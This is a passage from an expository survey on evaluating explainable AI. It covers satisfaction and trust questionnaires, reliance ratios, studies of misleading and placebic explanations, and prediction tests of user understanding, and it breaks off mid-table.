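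Ratings also take little work to collect. Users can rate the seven statements in a minute, whereas a study in which people think aloud produces recordings that researchers have to transcribe and analyze. Researchers can put the name of any system into the statements, which in principle lets them compare a hiring tool with a medical one. Satisfaction also matters because users may not read explanations they dislike. If managers stop opening explanations they find tiresome, it won't matter how much volunteers learned from them in a laboratory.

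These are good reasons to collect ratings, but users can't judge everything in the questionnaire. The applicant can tell whether she got an answer to her question, but not whether the answer was true.

### How researchers check a questionnaire

Researchers often begin by asking experts whether each statement belongs. The content validity ratio, which Lawshe introduced in 1975, turns their votes into a number:

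content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of experts and n is the number who call the statement essential. The ratio is 1 if all the experts call it essential, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. If 12 of 15 experts call a statement essential, the ratio is (12 − 7.5) / 7.5 = 0.6.

Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, used this method with 15 experts to adapt another questionnaire, the System Causability Scale, into Italian. They required a ratio of at least 0.49, which meant at least 12 votes, since 11 give only 0.47. They removed one of the ten statements, that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly, because it scored 0.08. They then had five students think aloud while answering, to check that people read the statements as intended. Neither step tests the questionnaire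 with many users rating real explanations.

For that, researchers usually calculate Cronbach's alpha, an estimate of reliability based on how closely the answers to different statements go together. In its standardized form, for k statements with an average correlation of r between them, it is:

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Five statements with an average correlation of 0.7 give an alpha of 3.5 / 3.8 = 0.92. Researchers commonly accept any alpha above 0.7. Alpha also rises with the number of statements. With an average correlation of only 0.4, five statements give 0.77 and 20 give 0.93.

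A high alpha means that the statements measure something in common, but it doesn't identify what that is. Alpha would also be high if every manager answered according to how much she liked the screen design. *Effects of Feature-Based Explanation and Its Output Modality on User Satisfaction* asked users of a recommender system whether the explanation gave them enough information to assess the recommended item, whether it helped them understand why the system had recommended it, and whether they would enjoy using such a system. Alpha was 0.84, so the paper averaged the three answers and called the result overall satisfaction, although the same evidence would have equally supported calling it felt understanding.

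A better check is whether scales with different names give different results. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people compared a written list of reasons with a heatmap over the words as explanations of why a system had marked a product review as fake or genuine. They judged the explanations on satisfaction, understandability, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and mental effort, with two or three statements for each. Every scale's alpha was at least 0.71. But after allowing for random error, the estimated correlation was 0.99 between satisfaction and understandability, and 0.96 between trust and decision support. For practical purposes, participants had given one overall verdict several times, which psychologists call a halo effect.

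The study's design may have exaggerated the correlations between answers on different topics. Participants saw both explanations side by side and chose the better one on every statement, so a strong general preference could easily decide all their answers. Only mental effort was less closely related to the other topics, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.35. It was also the only topic on which choosing an explanation counted against it, so participants misreading those statements could explain some of the difference.

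### What Hoffman and colleagues tested

Hoffman and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the Explanation Satisfaction Scale was valid, but Baer and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it "has not been psychometrically validated". The two groups disagree about how much a few small tests can establish.

Hoffman and colleagues first collected votes on nine draft statements from 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers, only three of whom identified themselves as psychologists. Voters could call a statement essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. Lawshe's ratio counts only the "essential" votes, but Hoffman and colleagues also counted the "useful" ones, which makes it much easier for a statement to pass. A statement that 12 voters called essential, 20 useful and 3 unnecessary would score −0.31 by Lawshe's method and 0.83 by theirs. Even with this easier count, the average ratio among voters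 with doctorates was 0.43, below the recommended minimum of 0.50. Among computer scientists it was 0.60. Hoffman and colleagues dropped one statement, that the explanation contained irrelevant details, because many voters found it confusing.

They then reported an alpha of 0.86 without saying whose ratings it came from. They also reported an average correlation of 0.71 between statements, which is hard to reconcile with that alpha, since eight statements with that correlation should give an alpha of about 0.95.

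In the last test, eight students and junior researchers from Hoffman's institute rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but not statistically significant by the usual standard (p < .08, rather than .05). The higher average also exceeds the published scale's maximum of 40, which comes from eight statements worth up to five points each. Perhaps the volunteers answered all nine draft statements. The test was easy because the bad explanations were sparse, included irrelevant material and contained errors. It didn't show whether users' ratings can separate a correct explanation from a fluent, detailed and wrong one, which is the harder problem for XAI.

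Baer and colleagues are right that the tests of the scale don't amount to a validation, but wrong if they mean that nobody tested it. The 2018 paper doesn't analyze whether the statements measure one thing or several, retest the same people, or compare the scale with trust scales or with tested understanding. Later studies have added evidence of internal consistency, such as the alpha of 0.91 in *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, but that evidence doesn't answer the other questions.

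Researchers also use different versions of the scale. The 2018 version ended with a statement about judging when to trust the system, which the 2023 version left out. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) keeps that statement. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) has one about how trustworthy the system is, which a user could agree with without knowing when to doubt it. Baer and colleagues used only five statements, because the other two assumed that participants knew how to use the model or how accurate it was. Averages of 3.9 and 3.7 in two studies may therefore come from different statements, which weakens the argument that ratings are easy to compare.

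### Two other scales

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, proposed the System Causability Scale for experts such as doctors. "Causability" is their word for how well an explanation gives a particular user causal understanding in a particular setting. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, had a different aim. They wanted to rate a whole series of explanations, such as a conversation in which a rejected applicant asks one question after another. The original papers differ greatly in how much testing they report:

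| Scale | Statements | Experts who judged the statements | People who rated explanations | Cronbach's alpha | Repeat test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 8 (7 in 2023) | 35 | 8 | 0.86 | None |
| System Causability Scale | 10 | None reported | 1 | Not reported | None |
| XEQ Scale | 18 | 13 | 238 | 0.96 | 35 people after four weeks |

The one person in the second row was a doctor who rated a tool for estimating the risk of heart disease. The doctor's answers totaled 43 out of 50, a score of 0.86, which Holzinger and colleagues offered only as an illustration. They modeled the questionnaire on the System Usability Scale, a "quick and dirty" measure of how easy a product is to use. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) points out that both questionnaires put brevity ahead of validity. The statements cover a wide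 range of topics, including whether the data contained all the relevant causal factors, whether users could change the level of detail, and whether the explanations arrived promptly.

Researchers have since used the scale as if it had established norms. According to *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), a score of 0.68 is average. That figure seems to come from the older usability scale, for which Holzinger and colleagues mention an average of 68 out of 100. They give no average for their own scale, and the two scales are scored differently.

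Wijekoon and colleagues collected 33 statements from earlier questionnaires, including the two above, and wrote seven new ones about interaction. After merging duplicates, they asked 13 XAI experts to judge the remaining 32 for relevance and clarity, and kept 18. Then 238 people each rated one of four sample experiences with a system that recommended university courses or assessed welfare applications. Two of the experiences were deliberately poor, with little variety and answers that didn't fit the user's question or level of knowledge.

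The better versions averaged 71 out of 90 and the poor ones 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance, but individual scores overlapped a great deal. Wijekoon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess from a person's 18 answers which version that person had seen. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The scale is therefore better at comparing groups than at telling whether one person had a good experience. In the repeat test, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.76, so roughly three quarters of the variation between people was stable over a month.

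The alpha of 0.96 is partly due to the scale's length. It implies an average correlation of about 0.55 between statements, and five statements with that correlation would have an alpha of only 0.86. The answers also depended mostly on a single factor, although Wijekoon and colleagues divide the statements into learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement. The statement that the experience had improved the user's understanding of how the AI system works had the weakest connection to that factor. The statement that it had answered all the user's explanation needs had one of the strongest. The XEQ Scale therefore seems to be a reasonably consistent measure of how people liked the experience, and felt understanding is a fairly small part of it. Wijekoon and colleagues didn't compare it with any other scale in the same study.

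### What else affects the ratings

Averaging different kinds of statement can hide what users think. Suppose the applicant gives the explanation 5 for each of the first four statements on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, about understanding, satisfaction, detail and completeness, and 2 for each of the last three, about use, goals and accuracy. The manager gives it 5 for satisfaction, use, goals and accuracy, but she doesn't follow how the system works and gives it 2 for understanding, detail and completeness. Both totals are 26, so the averages are the same. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting each statement separately.

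Some questionnaire statements can also give an explanation a lower score for being honest about what it omits. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) compared telling users what an explanation left out with a chatbot that also supplied related information. Users consistently found the chatbot more useful, and the paper suggests that disclosure alone may have made users more aware of what was missing. If so, a company could raise its scores for detail by not disclosing the limits of its explanations.

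People's ratings may also reflect how they feel about the result or the advice. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that people were more satisfied with counterfactuals they rated higher for feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust. Feasibility concerns whether a person could act on the advice, not whether the explanation describes the model correctly. The applicant can't undo her eight-month gap, so she may give an accurate counterfactual a low rating. In the well-being study, the researchers adjusted for the error in each prediction because users might rate an explanation lower when the prediction itself looked wrong.

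Another problem is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. Half of the statements in the System Usability Scale are unfavorable, such as that the system is unnecessarily complex, so a person who ticks "agree" for all ten gets 50 out of 100. All ten statements in the System Causability Scale are favorable, so the same person would score 0.8 out of 1. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has had no unfavorable statement to offset this bias since Hoffman and colleagues dropped the one about irrelevant details. They had a fair reason, since reversed statements do confuse people. If agreement bias is equally strong in every group, it mainly inflates the averages and distorts comparisons between groups less.

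A baseline is also hard to establish, because people who saw no explanation can't sensibly rate one. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, that group skipped the statements about the AI agent, so the study could compare satisfaction between kinds of explanation but couldn't show that any of them was better than none. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* did collect ratings from a control group. People who received explanations of individual diagnoses were more satisfied than the control group, but those who received only a general explanation of the AI at the start were not. The researchers concluded that users had rated the situation in front of them and that a global understanding of the system made no difference to their ratings. Without the control group, they might have credited the general explanation with whatever satisfaction its readers reported.

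Satisfaction ratings also depend on what surrounds an explanation, such as the agent and the interface. *Beyond Satisfaction* measures "satisfaction with the agent" as the average of three answers, two of which are about whether the participant enjoyed the agent or working with it. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* found no significant difference in satisfaction between people who saw useful explanations and people who saw placebic ones. It was hard to compare either group with people who saw no explanations, because the rest of the screen blurred each time the agent explained something, making their interfaces noticeably different.

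Users' own success may affect their answers in the same way. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 people answer questions with help from a virtual agent. They wrote their own questionnaire because they considered the Explanation Satisfaction Scale unsuitable for untrained users. Participants who rated the agent as more explainable also trusted it more and performed better. But participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, and filled in the questionnaire at the end. Those who knew they had done well could have given the explanations some of the credit. Asking for the ratings before revealing the scores would remove that possibility.

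People who judge an explanation on its own may miss differences that they notice in a direct comparison. In *HiBRIDGE* (2026), a study of a robot that talks with groups, two styles of explanation scored 4.28 and 4.18 out of 5 on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which was not a significant difference. When participants saw both styles side by side for the same video clip, they chose the first significantly more often. Both averages were close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a better explanation to score higher.

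## Measuring trust and reliance

A manager can be satisfied with an explanation and still ignore the ranking it explains. Researchers study whether explanations change how people treat a system by asking about trust or by watching whether people follow the system's advice. Both measures are often called trust. Rong and colleagues found that some studies used questionnaires, while others used the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the user's decision matched the system's output.

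### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See's 2004 paper on automation describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition. Reliance is behavior, such as following advice, so researchers can observe it directly. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, so a hiring system is trustworthy to the extent that it ranks applicants accurately and fairly, whatever anyone thinks of it.

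A manager may distrust a system's ranking of applicants but follow it because she has only one afternoon to review 200 applications. She may also trust the ranking in general but overrule it for an applicant she has worked with. In some questionnaires, users rate how competent or trustworthy the system seems, but these ratings still describe the user's opinion.

### The XAI trust scale

The trust scale in *Measures for explainable AI* has eight statements, with the same five answers as the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Three statements describe the tool: its outputs are very predictable, it works very quickly, and it can do the task better than a novice. The other five describe the user's attitude to the tool: she is confident in it, can count on it to be correct all the time, feels safe relying on it for right answers, is wary of it, and likes using it for making decisions.

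Hoffman and colleagues built the scale from older questionnaires, mainly one by Cahour and Forzy. The statement about wariness comes from scales by Jian and Wang, the comparison with a novice from Schaefer's work on trust in robots, and the statement about liking the system from Madsen and Gregor. Many older questions were too specific to reuse, such as how many errors people expected to make in 200 trials with a device for spotting camouflaged soldiers.

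*Measures for explainable AI* reports that several of the older scales are reliable and treats their high Cronbach's alpha values as evidence of validity. But alpha can't establish validity, and a new selection of statements needs its own tests.

The statement about wariness helps offset agreement bias if the researchers reverse its score. Other statements are harder to defend. No hiring system is correct all the time, so a well-informed manager should disagree with the statement that it is, which lowers her trust score. The statements about speed and predictability are also a problem, because a fast and predictable system can still be wrong.

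Trust ratings have some connection with behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Reported reliance tended to be lower among people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions and higher among those who used the AI's explanations. Checking the evidence may have made people more cautious, or people who were already cautious may have been more likely to check it.

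### Why more trust is not always better

If a system is right 60% of the time, an explanation that persuades managers to trust it completely does harm. Lee and See argued that trust should be calibrated, meaning it should match what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is over-trust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

Explanations can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a system's accuracy. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019) that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to humans. Asking people to estimate accuracy makes calibration easier to check. If a manager guesses that a system is right 60% of the time and the true figure is 85%, her estimate is 25 points too low. A rating on a five-point trust scale can't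 be compared with the true figure, because nobody knows which score corresponds to 85%.

Hoffman and colleagues object that the calibration metaphor treats trust as a single state that moves toward one stable, ideal value. They argue that people always have some mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust, and may trust a system for one task while mistrusting it for another. Suppose the hiring system is right about 95% of clerical applicants and 55% of engineers, with equal numbers of each. A manager who expects it to be right 75% of the time for both jobs has the correct average, but she trusts it too little for clerks and too much for engineers.

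Researchers can answer part of this objection by measuring trust separately for each kind of job. Changes over time are harder to deal with. Trust can collapse after a conspicuous error and recover slowly, but a questionnaire at the end of a study measures it at only one moment. People also give the same rating for different reasons. One manager may accept the ranking because it comes from a computer, and another because she has checked it against 50 past decisions.

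### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance can be measured by counting how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, but people can agree with a system without relying on it. If a manager decided to interview an applicant before the system recommended him, her final decision doesn't show whether she relied on the system.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide, see the advice and decide again. They set aside the cases in which the advice agrees with the person's first answer and calculate two ratios from the rest:

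relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice / times she started wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept her right answer / times she started right and the advice was wrong

Suppose a company tests its managers on 100 past applicants whose suitability it now knows. The system is right about 80 of them. A typical manager is right about 65 on her own. She and the system agree on 55 applicants, and both are right about 50 of those. Of the 45 on whom they disagree, the system is right about 30 and the manager about 15. The company shows explanations to half of its managers, with these results for a typical manager in each group:

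| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Relative AI reliance | 12 of 30 (40%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 12 of 15 (80%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Right final decisions | 74 of 100 | 77 of 100 |

The explanations raise both trust and accuracy, but managers who see them reject only half as many of the system's errors. Accuracy improves because the system is right in two thirds of the disagreements. If the system and the managers were each right in 20 disagreements, and managers accepted correct answers and rejected errors at the same rates as before, they would make 24 right decisions without explanations and 22 with them. The better result in the table, 77, is still below the 80 that the system gets right alone.

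The ratios can also show whether people distinguish good advice from bad. Without explanations, managers keep their first answer 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, a gap of 20 points. With explanations, the figures are 40% and 30%. The managers now follow the system more often, but the gap has shrunk to 10 points, so they are worse at telling when they should follow it.

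Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI's advice was right for half of the reviews, by design. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the advice. Relative AI reliance was 29.59% without highlighting and 38.87% with it, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.87% without highlighting and 69.45% with it, which was not a significant difference.

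In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, the group without highlighting kept its first answer about 72% of the time when that answer was right and 70% of the time when it was wrong, which suggests that people mostly stuck with their first answer either way. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the group's high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. With highlighting, the figures were 69% and 61%, so the explanations may have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones a little better, though that group's final accuracy was only 56%.

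Trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so the explanations seem to have changed behavior without changing trust. Across both groups, people who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, which means more trust went with better decisions on the first measure and worse decisions on the second. These associations were weak, and people rated their trust after the task, so their behavior could have influenced the rating.

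Asking for a first answer also changes the task, since people who have already thought about a case may be less willing to follow the AI. Buçinca and colleagues observed this effect in experiments on judging food. Most researchers accept this drawback. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 asked for decisions both before and after the advice. Ten used the ratios from Schemmer and colleagues, and another ten counted how often people followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Raees and Papangelis concluded that trust ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

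### Early evidence that explanations can mislead

Between 2019 and 2021, three groups of researchers showed how explanations could increase trust or reliance without helping people judge the system.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied decisions about whether to release defendants on bail. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most often wanted it to ignore race and gender and to consider past jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored past jail terms and missed court dates.

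They also produced three sets of rules as explanations of the model. Other facts about a defendant, such as income or home ownership, can stand in for race and gender, so a set of rules can leave both out and still reproduce most of the model's predictions. Each explanation matched the model in at least 97% of cases. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

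| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
| --- | --- |
| The model's real rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates but not race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is very large. Most students reasonably based their answers on whether race and gender appeared in the rules, but their trust was misplaced because the explanations were wrong about what drove the model. An explanation can therefore predict a model's outputs almost perfectly and still have poor correctness.

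Explanations can also raise trust when they contain no useful information. Such explanations are called placebic. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let her go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said only that she had to make copies. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried the same idea with an app that recommended meals. For example, the app asked for the user's age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account".

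Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used the app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Two of the ten people who saw no explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Real explanations may still have had an advantage over placebic ones, because six people in the real group agreed strongly, compared with three in the placebic group. But eight people in the placebic group felt that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six in the real group.

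The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without an explanation chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did. The groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance, and Eiband and colleagues described their results without testing them statistically. They recommended that future studies include a placebic explanation for comparison, to show how much of an effect comes from an explanation's content.

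*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) was a much larger study of reliance, with 1,626 participants. Bansal and colleagues had noticed that earlier studies usually paired people with a far more accurate AI. In one such experiment, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that persuades people to follow it more often will look like an improvement. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that following it blindly wouldn't be the best strategy.

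Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, average accuracy was 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI. It was 89% for people who saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% for those who also saw the most influential words. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

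Showing people the most influential words in book reviews improved their accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught them to rely on the AI less. An explanation may therefore do less harm when people already know enough to challenge it.

Explanations written by an expert, which argued for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure, did not significantly improve accuracy on beer reviews. But 70% of people found the AI's help useful when it came with these explanations, compared with 57% when they saw just the AI's answer and confidence.

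### What newer studies confirm and qualify

In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This average doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved, because that depends on the system in each study.

A 2026 experiment by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, reported in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, resembles the hiring example. In it, 218 people, 40% of whom had experience as recruiters, rated the suitability of six job applicants from 0 to 100. They saw each applicant's CV and a score from an algorithm. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five facts, such as work experience and English skills, had affected the score. When a score was too low, the bars were too, and participants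 could have noticed this by comparing them with the CV. For example, one chart showed an applicant's English lowering his score, although his CV described him as fluent.

The charts raised people's sense of understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5. They made little difference to how closely people followed the accurate scores, but people who saw them stayed closer to the inaccurate ones. This confirms Bansal and colleagues' worry in a task where people can partly adjust a score instead of accepting or rejecting it. It also shows that giving people the means to catch an error isn't enough if they don't make the comparison.

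*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment found no clear harm from explanations, but it also didn't show that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. If most of the advice was right, the whole gain could have come from people following advice slightly more often, whether it was right or wrong.

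This fits the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations mainly helped people accept correct advice. The evidence that explanations help people reject wrong advice is much weaker. Raees and Papangelis report that feature attributions and examples, two of the most common kinds of explanation, had no effect on appropriate reliance in the studies they reviewed. But 20 of the 22 studies used people without relevant expertise, and specialists might have been better at recognizing a bad explanation.

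### When trust is a legitimate aim

Trust is still a reasonable goal when it rests on an ability to assess the system, one of the six clusters in the abilities-based account. If the hiring system is accurate and fair, a manager who ignores it will reject good applicants, and an explanation that changes her mind helps them. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls it arguably naive to think that someone meaningfully oversees an AI if explanations only make her trust it blindly. As the title suggests, she needs a way to verify the AI's advice.

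To show that an explanation builds this kind of trust, a study must include a bad system as well as a good one. The company could prepare two versions of its hiring system, one sound and one that penalizes women for employment gaps, and explain both by the same method. The explanations should raise managers' trust in the sound version and lower it in the flawed one. If they raise trust equally in both, they are only persuasive. In a similar small test, Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore their biased model by asking for different explanations, for instance by race or gender, and only one of the six trusted it.

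The study also has to test directly whether managers can tell if a score is reasonable. They could judge 40 scores, half of them wrong. They should make their own decision about each applicant before and after seeing the system's score, so that researchers can calculate both reliance ratios. Another group, given placebic explanations, would show how much trust comes from merely receiving a reason.

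The researchers then have to compare managers' test results with their trust in each version. If trust depends on the ability to assess the system, managers who do well on the test should trust the sound version much more than the flawed one, and managers who do badly should show a smaller difference. If trust in the sound version rises equally for everyone, including managers who can't recognize a wrong score, something other than that ability is probably responsible.

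This standard is too demanding for some people. A rejected applicant can't test the system on 40 cases, but she might reasonably trust it because an independent auditor has tested it. Her trust then depends on the auditor's ability to assess the system, so the study should test that ability. It should also check whether the applicant would trust the system less if the auditor had found it unfair.

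## Testing what a user can do after an explanation

A manager who judges 40 scores, half of them wrong, shows whether she can assess the hiring system. Researchers have also built tests of predicting, intervening and explaining. In each test, the participant studies some information about the system and answers a question to which the researcher already knows the answer. For the hiring system, the tests might look like this:

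| Ability | What the manager sees | What the researcher withholds | How the researcher scores the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessing | Explanations from two ranking systems | Which system picks better employees | Right or wrong choice |
| Predicting (forward simulation) | A new application, after she has studied others with explanations | The system's decision on it | Share of decisions she predicts correctly |
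| Predicting (counterfactual simulation) | An application, its result, an explanation, and an edited copy of the application | The result for the edited copy | Share of results she predicts correctly |
| Intervening | A rejected application and an explanation | Which changes would earn an interview | Run her edited version through the system |
| Explaining | Several decisions with explanations | The rule or fault behind them | Judges compare her account with the known rule or fault |

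### Choosing the better of two models

A choice between two models tests people's ability to assess them only if people can't just pick the one with the higher accuracy. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained two models for which that strategy fails. Both sorted posts from internet discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The first was trained on the original posts, which contain accidental clues such as authors' names, and the second on posts with many of these clues removed. On unseen posts from the same collection, the first model was right 94.0% of the time and the second 88.6%. But on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the first was right 57.3% of the time and the second 69.0%.

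The participants knew something about religion but weren't experts in machine learning. They saw six documents with up to six influential words for each model, and chose the model they thought would work better in the real world. Someone who noticed that a model relied on an author's name could work out that it would do badly elsewhere.

The test had four versions with 100 people each, and most people chose the cleaned model in all four. LIME's words helped more than those from a simpler method, and documents that covered many different influential words helped more than randomly chosen ones. But nobody chose without an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how much explanations add to reading the documents. Each person also made only one choice, which guessing would get right half the time, so the results can't identify which individuals were able to assess the models.

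### Predicting what the system will do

If a model is simple enough, researchers can put the whole of it on the screen. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, gave 69 students, data-mining experts and other IT specialists decision trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and birds. In the "classify" task, a form of forward simulation, respondents saw a tree and a table of ten facts about an animal, and said which class the tree would give it. Fifty-two of them went on to harder tasks:

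| Task | What respondents had to do | Right answers | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | Find the tree's class for an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Validate | Say whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Explain | Say which facts must change, which must stay the same and which are irrelevant if the tree is to give a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
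| Discover | Find the rare property of a class, such as birds that can't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

Despite its name, the "explain" task tests intervening, because respondents start from the class they want and work back to the facts that would produce it. It also distinguished between respondents better than "classify". Almost everyone could do "classify", so a study that used only that task would not have shown most of the difference between experts and students. Experts averaged 96% on "explain" and 89% on "discover", compared with 83% and 64% for students.

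The choice of test cases matters too. The depth of the answer in the tree slowed respondents down most, more than the size of the tree did. A researcher could therefore make the same tree look easy or hard by choosing animals whose classes appear near the top or near the bottom.

People can't trace a neural network in this way, so they have to predict its outputs from explanations, and the explanations mustn't reveal the answer. The feature attribution for the applicant in 120th place ends with her score of 54. Even without that line, anyone could calculate it as 60 − 11 + 8 − 3. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) criticized three earlier studies in which people predicted outputs for the same cases that the explanations described. In its own forward test, participants studied explained examples, lost access to them, and then made predictions for new cases. They couldn't get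 the answers from the explanations, but they had to rely on memory, and some found it difficult to retain what they had learned.

Counterfactual simulation relies less on the user's memory. The manager could keep the applicant's record, score and attribution in front of her while she predicts whether the same record with five years' experience would earn an interview. The attribution describes the original record, so it doesn't directly reveal the answer.

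### How many right answers are enough

Suppose a manager predicts "interview" or "reject" for 20 new applications, ten with each result. If she tosses a coin every time, her chance of getting exactly k right is:

C(20, k) / 2²⁰

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k applications out of 20. Adding up the chances for 15 to 20 right answers gives 21,700 / 1,048,576, or about 2%. The chance of 14 or more is 60,460 / 1,048,576, or about 6%. By the usual 5% standard, she needs at least 15 right answers before a researcher can conclude that she wasn't guessing.

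That standard misses many people with modest ability. A manager with a 70% chance of predicting each application correctly will get 15 or more right only about 42% of the time. Group averages are more precise. If 50 managers each guess on 20 applications, the standard error of their average is √(0.25 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. An average of 55% would therefore be strong evidence that they weren't all guessing. This calculation assumes independent answers, but if all 50 managers see the same 20 applications, a shared hunch about a few applications can raise or lower everyone's score.

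If 80% of the applications in a test are rejections, a manager who always answers "reject" scores 80%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage:

balanced accuracy = (share of rejections she predicts correctly + share of interviews she predicts correctly) / 2

She gets all the rejections right and none of the interviews, so her balanced accuracy is 50%. A colleague who gets 75% of each right scores 75% on both measures, which looks worse than 80% on ordinary accuracy but is better than 50% on balanced accuracy.

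Participants can also score well by using prior knowledge. Hase and Bansal used a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and was right about 81% of the time. A participant who always recognized the true answer could predict the model correctly in about 81% of cases without thinking about the model. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the model classified half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones correctly, which reduces that participant's score to 50%. But the model's errors then make up half the test, compared with about a fifth of cases in normal use, so the scores don't show how well people would predict the model in practice.

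### What early prediction experiments found

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In addition to the film reviews, they used personal records, from which a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's outputs for edited cases, first without explanations and then with explanations of its outputs for the original cases. Each edit had a 50% chance of changing the output.

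The experiment compared five kinds of explanation. LIME was one of them. Anchor gives a rule that, when it applies, makes a particular output very likely. A prototype is a known example that resembles the input. A decision-boundary explanation edits the input step by step until the output changes, and the composite combined all four. Without explanations, average accuracy was 63% on film reviews and 71% on income records. With explanations, it changed by these numbers of percentage points:

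| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
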